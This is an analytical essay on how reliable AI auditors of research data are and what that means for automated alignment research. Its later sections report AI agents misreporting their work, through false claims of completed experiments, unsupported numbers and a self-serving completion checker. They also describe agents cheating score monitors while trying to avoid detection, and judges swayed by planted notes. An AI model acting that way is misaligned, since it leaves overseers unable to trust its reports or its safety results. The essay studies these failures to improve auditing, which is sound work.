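| 30% | 7.2% | 18.9% | 78.9% |
| 83% | 1.9% | 5.4% | 47.5% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.1% |

The 10% and 84.2% are The Economist's figures, as quoted by Cowen, for severe errors in top economics journals and in Project APE's AI-written papers. Both are rough because they come from AI audits, but the gap is large enough that a clean report should reassure us much less about an AI-written draft than about a paper from a top journal. At 83% recall, an AI-written draft with a clean report would still have almost an even chance of containing a severe error.

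An auditor that flags many sound studies also gives less informative clean reports. If it flags 83% of faulty studies but also half of the sound ones (s = 0.5), an error remains in 10.2% of the studies it clears, instead of 5.4%. If it flags half of the faulty studies and half of the sound ones, the chance of an error after a clean report is 25%, the same as before the audit.

Someone who relies on many studies at once, such as a person writing a literature review, needs much higher recall. If 100 independent studies all have clean reports, the chance that none contains an error is about 0.4% at 83% recall, or (1 − 0.054)¹⁰⁰, compared with 72% at 99% recall and 97% at 99.9%. Getting from 99% to 99.9% may be difficult. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott cite a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that each additional nine of reliability takes about as much work as all the previous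 ones. The studies may also not be independent. If 20 use the same mislabelled dataset, one missed error affects all 20.

### When one type of error escapes

A single recall figure can obscure the fact that the auditor rarely finds one type of error. Suppose 25 of the 250 faulty studies have a wrong label in their source data, like the one in the Site 882 table, and the other 225 have an error that is visible in the code. The auditor finds 99% of the visible errors but only 10% of the wrong labels. On average it misses 2.25 visible errors and 22.5 wrong labels, so 3.2% of the studies it clears are faulty, about ten times the share if it found 99% of both types.

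Before the audit, 2.5% of the studies had a wrong label, compared with 2.9% of those with clean reports. The share goes up because the auditor removed most of the studies with the other type of error but hardly any with wrong labels. This assumes one error per faulty study. If the two types of error occur independently, the share falls slightly, to 2.3%. Either way, a clean report gives us almost no additional reason to trust the labels.

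Real systems have such gaps. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review services. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. One paper had lost its statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged this. This is worrying for data auditing because an unstated unit is also an omission. But the systems read only the papers, and an auditor with the data could sometimes work out what was missing.

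Access to the files doesn't always help. In one of Queen and colleagues' tests, all three auditors missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the research agent's files, but it was spread across several experiments.

Litvak's first set of test errors was so easy that the models quickly reached the maximum score, and he had to make harder ones. An auditor's reported recall therefore depends partly on how difficult its testers made the errors.

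*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar contrast in short computer programs. Claude caught five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. For bugs that required specialist knowledge, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer raised a different point, about sorting, and declared the implementation correct. The percentages are very uncertain because each experiment had only five functions, but the example shows that an auditor can declare work correct without understanding it.

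### Errors that give the expected result

People may also overlook an error because they like or expect the result it produces. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this on applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants analyzed invented data from a trial of a teaching programme, after learning that six real trials of similar programmes had all found positive effects.

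The data used 99 to mark missing test scores, as documented in the codebook. Applicants who forgot to remove the 99s got a positive effect of about 0.15 standard deviations in one state and a negative effect of about 0.16 in another, when the correct answer was roughly zero in both. Ferman and Finamor randomly chose which state each applicant analyzed first, so some saw the expected result first and others the surprising one.

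The main analysis covered 788 applicants, all of whom had shown they could run a regression. When the first result was the expected one, 7.8% noticed the problem. Ferman and Finamor estimate that a surprising result raised detection by 1.41 percentage points, or about 18%. The evidence for this difference is borderline (two-sided p = 0.051) and depends mostly on a comparison they had not planned in advance. The planned comparison gives 1.03 points and is far from significant (p = 0.61). Better coders did not appear less prone to the bias. The more solid finding is that over 90% of these applicants missed the error at first, even though the codebook explained the 99s.

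A bias of this size hardly changes which errors survive when people miss nine in ten, but it would matter more for a good auditor. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of the errors that produce expected results and 94% of those that produce surprising ones, which is the same relative increase. It misses 20% of the first kind and 6% of the second. If the two kinds are equally common, more than three quarters of the surviving errors, all of which have clean reports, support what researchers already believed.

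No published experiment seems to have given AI auditors the same test. The nearest is *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), which had language models look for security flaws in computer code. Some models also received false notes, supposedly from a code-analysis program. These were either false assurances that the code contained a safety check it lacked or false alarms that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances cut the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models searched for the check and found it. A replication on seven new models confirmed this asymmetry.

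This resembles what Ferman and Finamor found in people, since the models looked harder when something seemed wrong. But another experiment mostly suggests the opposite. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to decide whether an agent had completed a task, and gave them tools to check. A single false note, claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work, overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. On four of five datasets, notes claiming that the agent had failed did more harm than notes claiming that it had succeeded. The exception was a set of software repairs, the dataset most like Liu and Gao's.

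More investigation would not necessarily have prevented these judges' errors. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 rows of a database, but deferred to the note and failed the agent anyway. Most of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges followed this pattern.

In both experiments, the misleading opinion came from outside, but an AI auditor may also trust a plausible result that no one has vouched for. *InquiTree* (2026) describes a simulated research environment that occasionally returned false but believable results and let agents redo a study if they were suspicious. Many models were about as accurate as random guessing at telling false results from real ones.

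Confirmation bias varies by model. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a confirmation bias of 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and no detectable bias for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 5. But Sonnet 4.6 was one of the judges that Brown and colleagues misled, so a model that shows no bias on one test may still be biased on another.

Bias can also affect which checks an auditor runs. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines this kind of bias in how language models select evidence, rather than in how they interpret it. An auditor that assumes a rainfall column is in millimetres might check that no value is negative. A column in inches would pass too, so the auditor would become more confident for no good reason. Comparing one town's yearly total with an outside source is a better check because it could show that the assumption is wrong.

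Authors' explanations can mislead an auditor too. *Confidently Incorrect*, by the software tester Keith Klain (2026), describes an Anthropic report in which an AI reviewer flagged about 1% of a model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. An auditor could reduce this risk by examining the data and code before reading the authors' conclusions. Checking each claim separately may also help. When Liu and Gao had a model do this before giving a verdict, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points, though a second model's gain was smaller and not significant.

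### Do people check less after a machine has checked?

Radiologists sometimes receive the equivalent of a clean report, when an AI program labels an X-ray "normal". Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, studied what happens when that label is wrong. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with labels they believed came from AI programs. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves and had marked four cancers as normal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the false labels, depending on how they received the labels.

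These percentages come from only five radiologists and four cancers, but the increase is large and fits earlier work. Bernstein and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which 46% of readings detected a cancer without computer assistance, compared with 21% when the computer had failed to mark it. Experience protects radiologists only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system reduced accuracy from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

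Reviewing code takes longer than reading an X-ray, so the effect could differ. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs with planted problems. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They reported more minor problems than developers without AI, but no more serious ones. They also felt no more confident, so people can narrow their search without feeling reassured. In the trial with 103 teams, Brodeur and colleagues associated AI assistance with finding fewer major errors. Neither experiment tested a clean report, which gives a reviewer no particular lines to focus on.

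People don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if it came from an AI rather than a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0%), because it flagged more healthy patients.

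### Is a clean report still better than no audit?

Even weak auditors have some value. A clean report from an auditor with 30% recall lowers the chance of an error from 25% to 18.9%. For most published studies, the alternative is no check of the data at all, so there is no careful reader whom a clean report could make less vigilant.

AI assistance can be worthwhile even if it sometimes misleads people. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. With those figures, accuracy improves on average if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time.

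The argument is weaker when a person would otherwise have checked the study carefully. Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of errors when working alone but only 30% after seeing a clean report, and is as likely to find the errors the AI missed as any others. The table shows the share of errors that both the AI and the reviewer miss.

| | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 40% |
| AI with 83% recall, then reviewer | 12% |
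| AI with 30% recall, then reviewer | 49% |
| AI with 10% recall for wrong labels, then reviewer | 63% of wrong labels |

A good auditor catches enough errors to outweigh the reviewer's lower vigilance, but with a poor one, fewer errors are caught than with no auditor at all. Even an auditor that increases the total number of errors caught can make people less likely to find the types it can't detect. If the report listed those types, the reviewer would know where to keep looking. The reviewer could also examine the study before opening the report, so that the result can't make them less careful.

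### What a useful clean report would list

A clean report should list the checks that the auditor ran, the checks it could not run, and its recall for each type of error. Here is an invented example for a study of rainfall and crop yields:

| Type of error | Check | Outcome | Recall in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit error | Compared yearly rainfall with weather-service records for 40 of 52 stations | No mismatch | 45 of 50 |
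| Merge error | Counted rows and states before and after each join | All 50 states present | 58 of 60 |
| Timezone error | Not possible, because the file contains dates but no times | Unknown | – |
| Wrong label in the source data | Not possible, because the authors did not publish the original station records | Unknown | – |

Readers can apply the formula to each row. If 5% of such studies have a unit error and the auditor has 90% recall, a clean report reduces the chance of a unit error in the data it checked to about 0.5%. The chance of a wrong label does not change, nor does the chance of a unit error at the other 12 stations.

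The list of checks matters because auditors built on the same model can look for different things, and a statement that "an AI found no errors" doesn't show what they looked for. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares AI reviewers with and without instruction files. The reviewer without one caught data sorted in reverse chronological order and code that assumed 365 trading days a year instead of about 252. But it usually missed a common mistake in how researchers start their model searches, which the reviewers with instruction files consistently flagged.

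Each check should also have been capable of failing. Ian Hussey, Lukas Jung and Jamie Cummins discuss one check, the GRIM test, in *Trustworthiness assessment tools must be trustworthy* (trustworthy.scientific.claims, 2026). If 20 people each give a whole-number answer, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. If each person's score is itself the average of five answers, 3.47 is possible. Hussey and colleagues spoke to at least five developers or groups whose tools use the test, and most did not know about this complication. By the same arithmetic, any average with two decimals is possible once a study has 100 participants, so passing the GRIM test is no evidence that such a study's averages are correct.

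Recall figures should be reported with the number of test errors behind them. Finding 45 of 50 errors is consistent with a true recall of about 78% to 97%. Running the same test repeatedly doesn't resolve this uncertainty. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran AI code reviewers three times on eight cases. One difference between reviewers looked significant when Kwon treated the 24 results as independent (p = 0.017), but not after a correction for the repeated cases (p = 0.06).

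It also helps to separate subtle errors from obvious ones, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does for errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Three of the stronger systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, and most systems did better as the errors became more obvious. A single confidence score for the whole study would be a poor substitute for these detection rates, because such scores were badly calibrated in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's tests.

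The report should include the findings that the auditor rejected. Kwon points out that stricter filtering raises precision but also hides the real errors it filters out. Suppose an adjudicator discarded a warning about the rainfall units because the paper said "millimetres". Someone who knows the region could recognize the mistake in a minute, but only if the warning is still in the report.

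## What is at stake in automated alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, for example by refusing dangerous requests and not lying to users. Automated alignment research is done largely by AI agents. It produces papers, data and code, so an AI auditor can check it much as it would check an economics study. But a missed data error could do more harm here than in a study of crops, because a company may rely on the result when deciding whether to release a powerful AI system.

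### What agents can already do

In an earlier study, described in Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, agents worked only on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, flattery, revealing private information, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

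Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote a training program and ran it for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and returned only the scores. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

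If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.7, training has closed 0.1 / 0.4 = 25% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these percentages across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods beat experienced researchers' best ideas on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had proposed any. This comparison favours the agents, since the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version that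 Anthropic released.

### How data errors arise in alignment experiments

In a typical alignment experiment, code sends prompts to a model and stores its answers, another program or model scores them, and the code averages the scores. Each of these steps can go wrong without stopping the program.

A score can be on the wrong scale or point in the wrong direction. On Chen and colleagues' benchmarks, 1 is a perfect score. They also used an AI to provoke bad behaviour in conversations and rated the results from 1 to 10, with higher scores for worse behaviour. If a programmer expects percentages and writes code that flags any conversation rated above 50, the code will never flag anything, and every model will look safe.

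A faulty join can attach answers to the wrong labels. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, and a detector classifies all 1,000 correctly. One answer goes missing halfway through the file, and the code matches answers to labels by row order, so every later answer gets its neighbour's label. In the second half, the detector's output matches the label only when two neighbouring answers happen to be of the same kind, which occurs 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). The detector's measured accuracy is then a believable 79% instead of 100%.

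Test questions can also leak into the training data. Suppose a model answers 60% of new questions correctly and 95% of those it trained on. If 60 of the 200 test questions were in its training data, it will score 70.5%, even though it is no better at answering new questions. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the hidden test under a separate user account and having a second model read each training program before it ran. Even careful researchers face this risk. One human proposal for reducing deception trains on SciQ, a public set of science questions. This was allowed, but SciQ was also the hidden test for a different behaviour, concealing uncertainty, and training on it for that behaviour would have leaked the test.

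Finally, an answer parser, the code that picks the score or final answer out of a longer text, can fail. Chen and colleagues' mathematics test takes the last number the model writes, so a model that correctly answers "42" and then mentions checking the result in 2 ways would get no credit. A similar failure can hide dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 20 of 200 test conversations, and an AI judge writes a report on each conversation. The harmful conversations need longer reports, and a length limit cuts off 15 of those reports before the score. If the code enters zero when it finds no score, the measured rate of harmful behaviour falls from 10% to 2.5%. If it drops those conversations instead, the measured rate is 2.7%.

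Training can change how a model writes and so make a parser fail. The error then affects the trained model but not the untrained one, as if clinics had weighed only the treated patients in pounds. Before using a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. This check is sensible, but if a parser fails on 15 of 200 responses, a random sample of 25 will miss all the failures about one time in eight. They also did the check before the agents' training had changed how the models wrote.

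Documented cases seem to be scarce, perhaps because few people have looked for them. One comes from a reader's comment on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong. According to a figure in the post, Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorized a paper. The reader pointed out that Anthropic had released the model in October 2025, two months before the paper appeared. The reader also found it suspicious that this small model had memorized something that the much stronger Fable had not. An AI auditor could have looked up the two dates and compared them.

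Many of these errors make bad behaviour look rarer than it is, or make a safe model and a dangerous one look alike. This is a particular problem in safety testing, where developers usually hope to find no bad behaviour. Ferman and Finamor's experiment weakly suggests that people are less likely to notice a data error when it produces the result they expect.

### How well agents report their own research

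The best evidence on whether AI-written papers match the underlying work comes from other sciences. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas that followed up on their own papers. Nine AI agents each carried out all 15 ideas and wrote a paper on every one. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared the 135 papers with their code and records, using criteria the scientists had reviewed. No paper met every criterion, and 114 failed the integrity check.

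| Integrity problem | Papers out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out test data used during development | 23 |
| Results typed in by hand but presented as computed | 2 |

The figure of 114 depends on a strict rule that failed a paper for missing a single integrity criterion. Across all the papers, the judge marked about 20% of the individual checks as failed. Newer agents also did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was judging its own work, but *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers and also ranked OpenAI's agents first. Claude passed 12 of those 30 papers and GPT-6 Astra only 6, so the pass rate depends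 heavily on the judge.

A check can miss an error if it relies on the same source that contains the error. The agent Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. The agent kept trusting this result in later reviews. Comparing the list with the original plan would have revealed the missing experiments.

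People make similar mistakes. Lee and colleagues' main results cover 135 papers from nine agents, but a later passage refers to 105 papers and calls GPT-5.6 Sol the only agent to pass any integrity checks. Seven agents would have written 105 papers, so the researchers probably added two agents and forgot to update the passage.

To check whether agents had invented the wrong numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. Of the 53 reported results that lacked support, 47 appeared in the files but measured something else. One paper reported an error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from another experiment. Another gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum computation, but the only match in the files was a step's running time of 1.57 seconds. These mistakes resemble merge errors, because a real value ends up attached to the wrong thing.

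An auditor therefore can't verify a number just by finding it somewhere in the files. That test accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Claude Opus 5.5, which saw each passage with the three closest matches from the files, still accepted 19 of the 53. A simple program that compared the words around each number with the labels in the files accepted only 7, but it also accepted only about a third of the correct numbers. The two worked best together. On claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, people confirmed 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted.

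Agents can also mislead readers with correct numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a study in which agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned the selection. After the study's author corrected for this selection, little of the claimed improvement was left.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked at the quality of the research itself. They gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use per agent, and asked the original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering and did not hide or misrepresent data, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. One agent tested a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which a reviewer called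 "a huge leap". A similar conclusion would be dangerous in a safety study that tried a few ways to detect deception and found none that worked.

One of these agents did catch a statistical error of its own. When a new experiment seemed to overturn its main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. This is encouraging, but the agent might not have checked if the error had supported the finding.

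### Why AI-made safety research could mislead developers

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated alignment research could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. The researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Developers can't safely put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They must rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it reveals.
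2. People are systematically bad at some of these judgements, so the research will contain errors that nobody notices.
3. Agents' errors will be harder to notice than people's. Agents learn to win human approval, make unfamiliar mistakes, produce more work than people can read, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.
4. Similar agents tend to be wrong together, so anyone who treats their results as independent will be overconfident.
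5. In most fields, later work exposes mistakes, but a developer might release a dangerous system before that happens.

The need for indirect evidence is hard to dispute. Although Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that benchmarks could measure, they describe the benchmarks as stand-ins for how a model would behave in use. They also did not test whether their improvements would persist after further training.

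Whether the parser read every score is a question of fact, so the claim about poor human judgement doesn't apply directly to data errors. It applies to questions on which experts may disagree, such as whether an honesty test predicts how an AI will behave in a crisis. Data errors still make the problem worse, because even someone with excellent judgement will reach the wrong conclusion if the parser has dropped most of the harmful conversations.

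The claim that agents' mistakes will be harder to notice is plausible but has less evidence. The errors that remain after any review are mostly subtle, in human research too. Bowkis and colleagues also worry that training agents on reviewers' verdicts teaches them to avoid only the mistakes that reviewers catch.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that agents try to get around reviewers. Their monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, the agent reran a method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to avoid detection, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its behaviour. This is reassuring, but it covers only the cheating that the monitors detected, and Claude Opus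 4.8 did both the research and the final check for cheating.

Choosing the highest-scoring method can also favor errors, even if no one cheats. An agent team that tries 150 methods keeps the one with the highest score, whether that score comes from a better method or a data error. If each method has a 1% chance of an error that greatly inflates its score, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the 150 has such an error, and a method with such an error will probably be chosen. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring every method with the same separate program and using a hidden benchmark. But an error in the scoring program could affect all 150 methods.

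The claim that similar agents are wrong together is better supported, both by the earlier evidence on shared blind spots and by the similar choices agents make in alignment research. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach. The agents also shared a literature survey that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had started, and the same model both conducted and judged the test conversations.

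A calculation shows how much a shared error matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Ten AI-written papers each test the model. A safe model always passes these tests, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. The new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times, so the chance that the model is scheming falls to 0.02%.

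Now suppose that all ten papers use the same scoring code, and that there is a 10% chance of an error in it that makes every model pass. A scheming model would then pass all ten tests about 10.1% of the time, so the chance that the model is scheming is

0.2 × 0.101 / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) = 2.5%

This is about a hundred times higher than the first estimate. Another hundred papers that use the same code would hardly change it. But if an auditor catches 90% of such errors, never flags sound code, and finds no errors in this code, the chance of scheming falls to 0.3%.

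Developers may be less gullible than this argument assumes. If they know that AI-written research is full of errors, they can give it less weight, and the main harm is then that the research is less useful. But a general discount doesn't correct for an error that the papers share. A developer who counts the ten papers as only five would put the chance of scheming at 0.8%, still only a third of the correct figure. With more papers, the developer's estimate would keep falling while the correct one barely moved.

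The premise that mistakes are discovered too late depends on how capable the system is. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. For now, a developer can often release a model to a few users, watch what it does and withdraw it if a safety result turns out to be wrong. This safeguard fails if a system could do irreversible harm or hide its behaviour from the people watching it.

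### How far checkable work can help

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that people can check much of the empirical work in alignment, and that this work can produce tools that help them check the rest. Chen and colleagues make a related point about their own study, which uses a benchmark rather than a fallible human to judge whether a method works.

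Data errors are a good place to start, because an auditor can settle many questions about them by running code. It can count the scores that the parser failed to read, compare the number of rows before and after a join, and search the training data for test questions. Researchers can also check a safety test by running it on a model they deliberately trained to misbehave. In the example of the cut-off reports, the parser missed three quarters of the harmful conversations. A model that behaved harmfully in all 200 conversations would have scored about 25% instead of 100%, which would have shown that the test was broken.

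These checks don't show whether the test measures the right thing. A deception benchmark may have perfect code and still reveal little about how a model behaves when it has something to gain by lying. Agents could help with this too, but so far they seem weak at judging research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models choose the same proposal as experienced researchers from pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. The 92 pairs in the test include only those with a clear difference in score, from researchers who felt confident. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and the 77% that Baig and colleagues estimate for other researchers.

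The gap is uncertain, because each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The human figure is also an estimate, since it often combines scores from different people. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, its choices matched the researchers' on only about 4 of the remaining 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Other leading models scored lower than Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

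Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in how agents used criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that an agent had hand-picked its examples. But they listed these serious flaws among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. The agents' internal reviewer never accepted a draft, either because it recognized bad research or because it may reject everything. For a safety decision, an AI auditor could therefore do much of the factual checking, but a person would still have to decide which flaws undermine the conclusion.

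### Comparing a missed error with a false alarm

A false alarm about a safety test wastes staff time and may delay a release, which can do some harm if the release contains a safety improvement. A missed error can lead a company to release a system that it would otherwise have held back. An auditor for safety decisions should therefore tolerate more false alarms than one that checks ordinary papers.

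Suppose 100 test results would each clear a model for release, and 10 of them contain a data error that hides dangerous behaviour. A company can choose between two auditors:

| | Selective auditor | Sensitive auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 98% |
| Sound results wrongly flagged | 5% | 50% |
| Errors missed | 2 | 0.2 |
| False alarms | 4.5 | 45 |

On average, the sensitive auditor misses 1.8 fewer errors but raises 40.5 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed error does more than 22.5 times as much harm as a false alarm (40.5 / 1.8). If each false alarm takes two days to resolve, that threshold equals 45 days of lost work. Releasing a dangerous AI system would clearly be worse than that, though a wrong coefficient in a paper that few people use might not be.

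This holds only if people investigate the alarms properly. Suppose the staff grow tired of false alarms and dismiss a fifth of the sensitive auditor's 9.8 correct findings, or about 2. About 2.2 errors would then get through in total. The selective auditor would do slightly better if its few reports got full attention. A company that wants a sensitive auditor therefore needs enough skilled people to handle its reports.

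The company must also decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Chen and colleagues rejected a training method for harming a model's general abilities only if a test showed a clear drop. That is reasonable in a search for promising methods, where a false alarm could rule out a good one. But their instruction-following test had only 200 prompts, so a method could lower a model's score by about 11 points and still pass.

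Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop alone could have been chance. But if the methods had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results weren't fully independent, because every model answered the same prompts, but the pattern still suggests a real loss. For a release decision, the developer should reverse the rule and require evidence, from a test large enough to provide it, that any loss is small.
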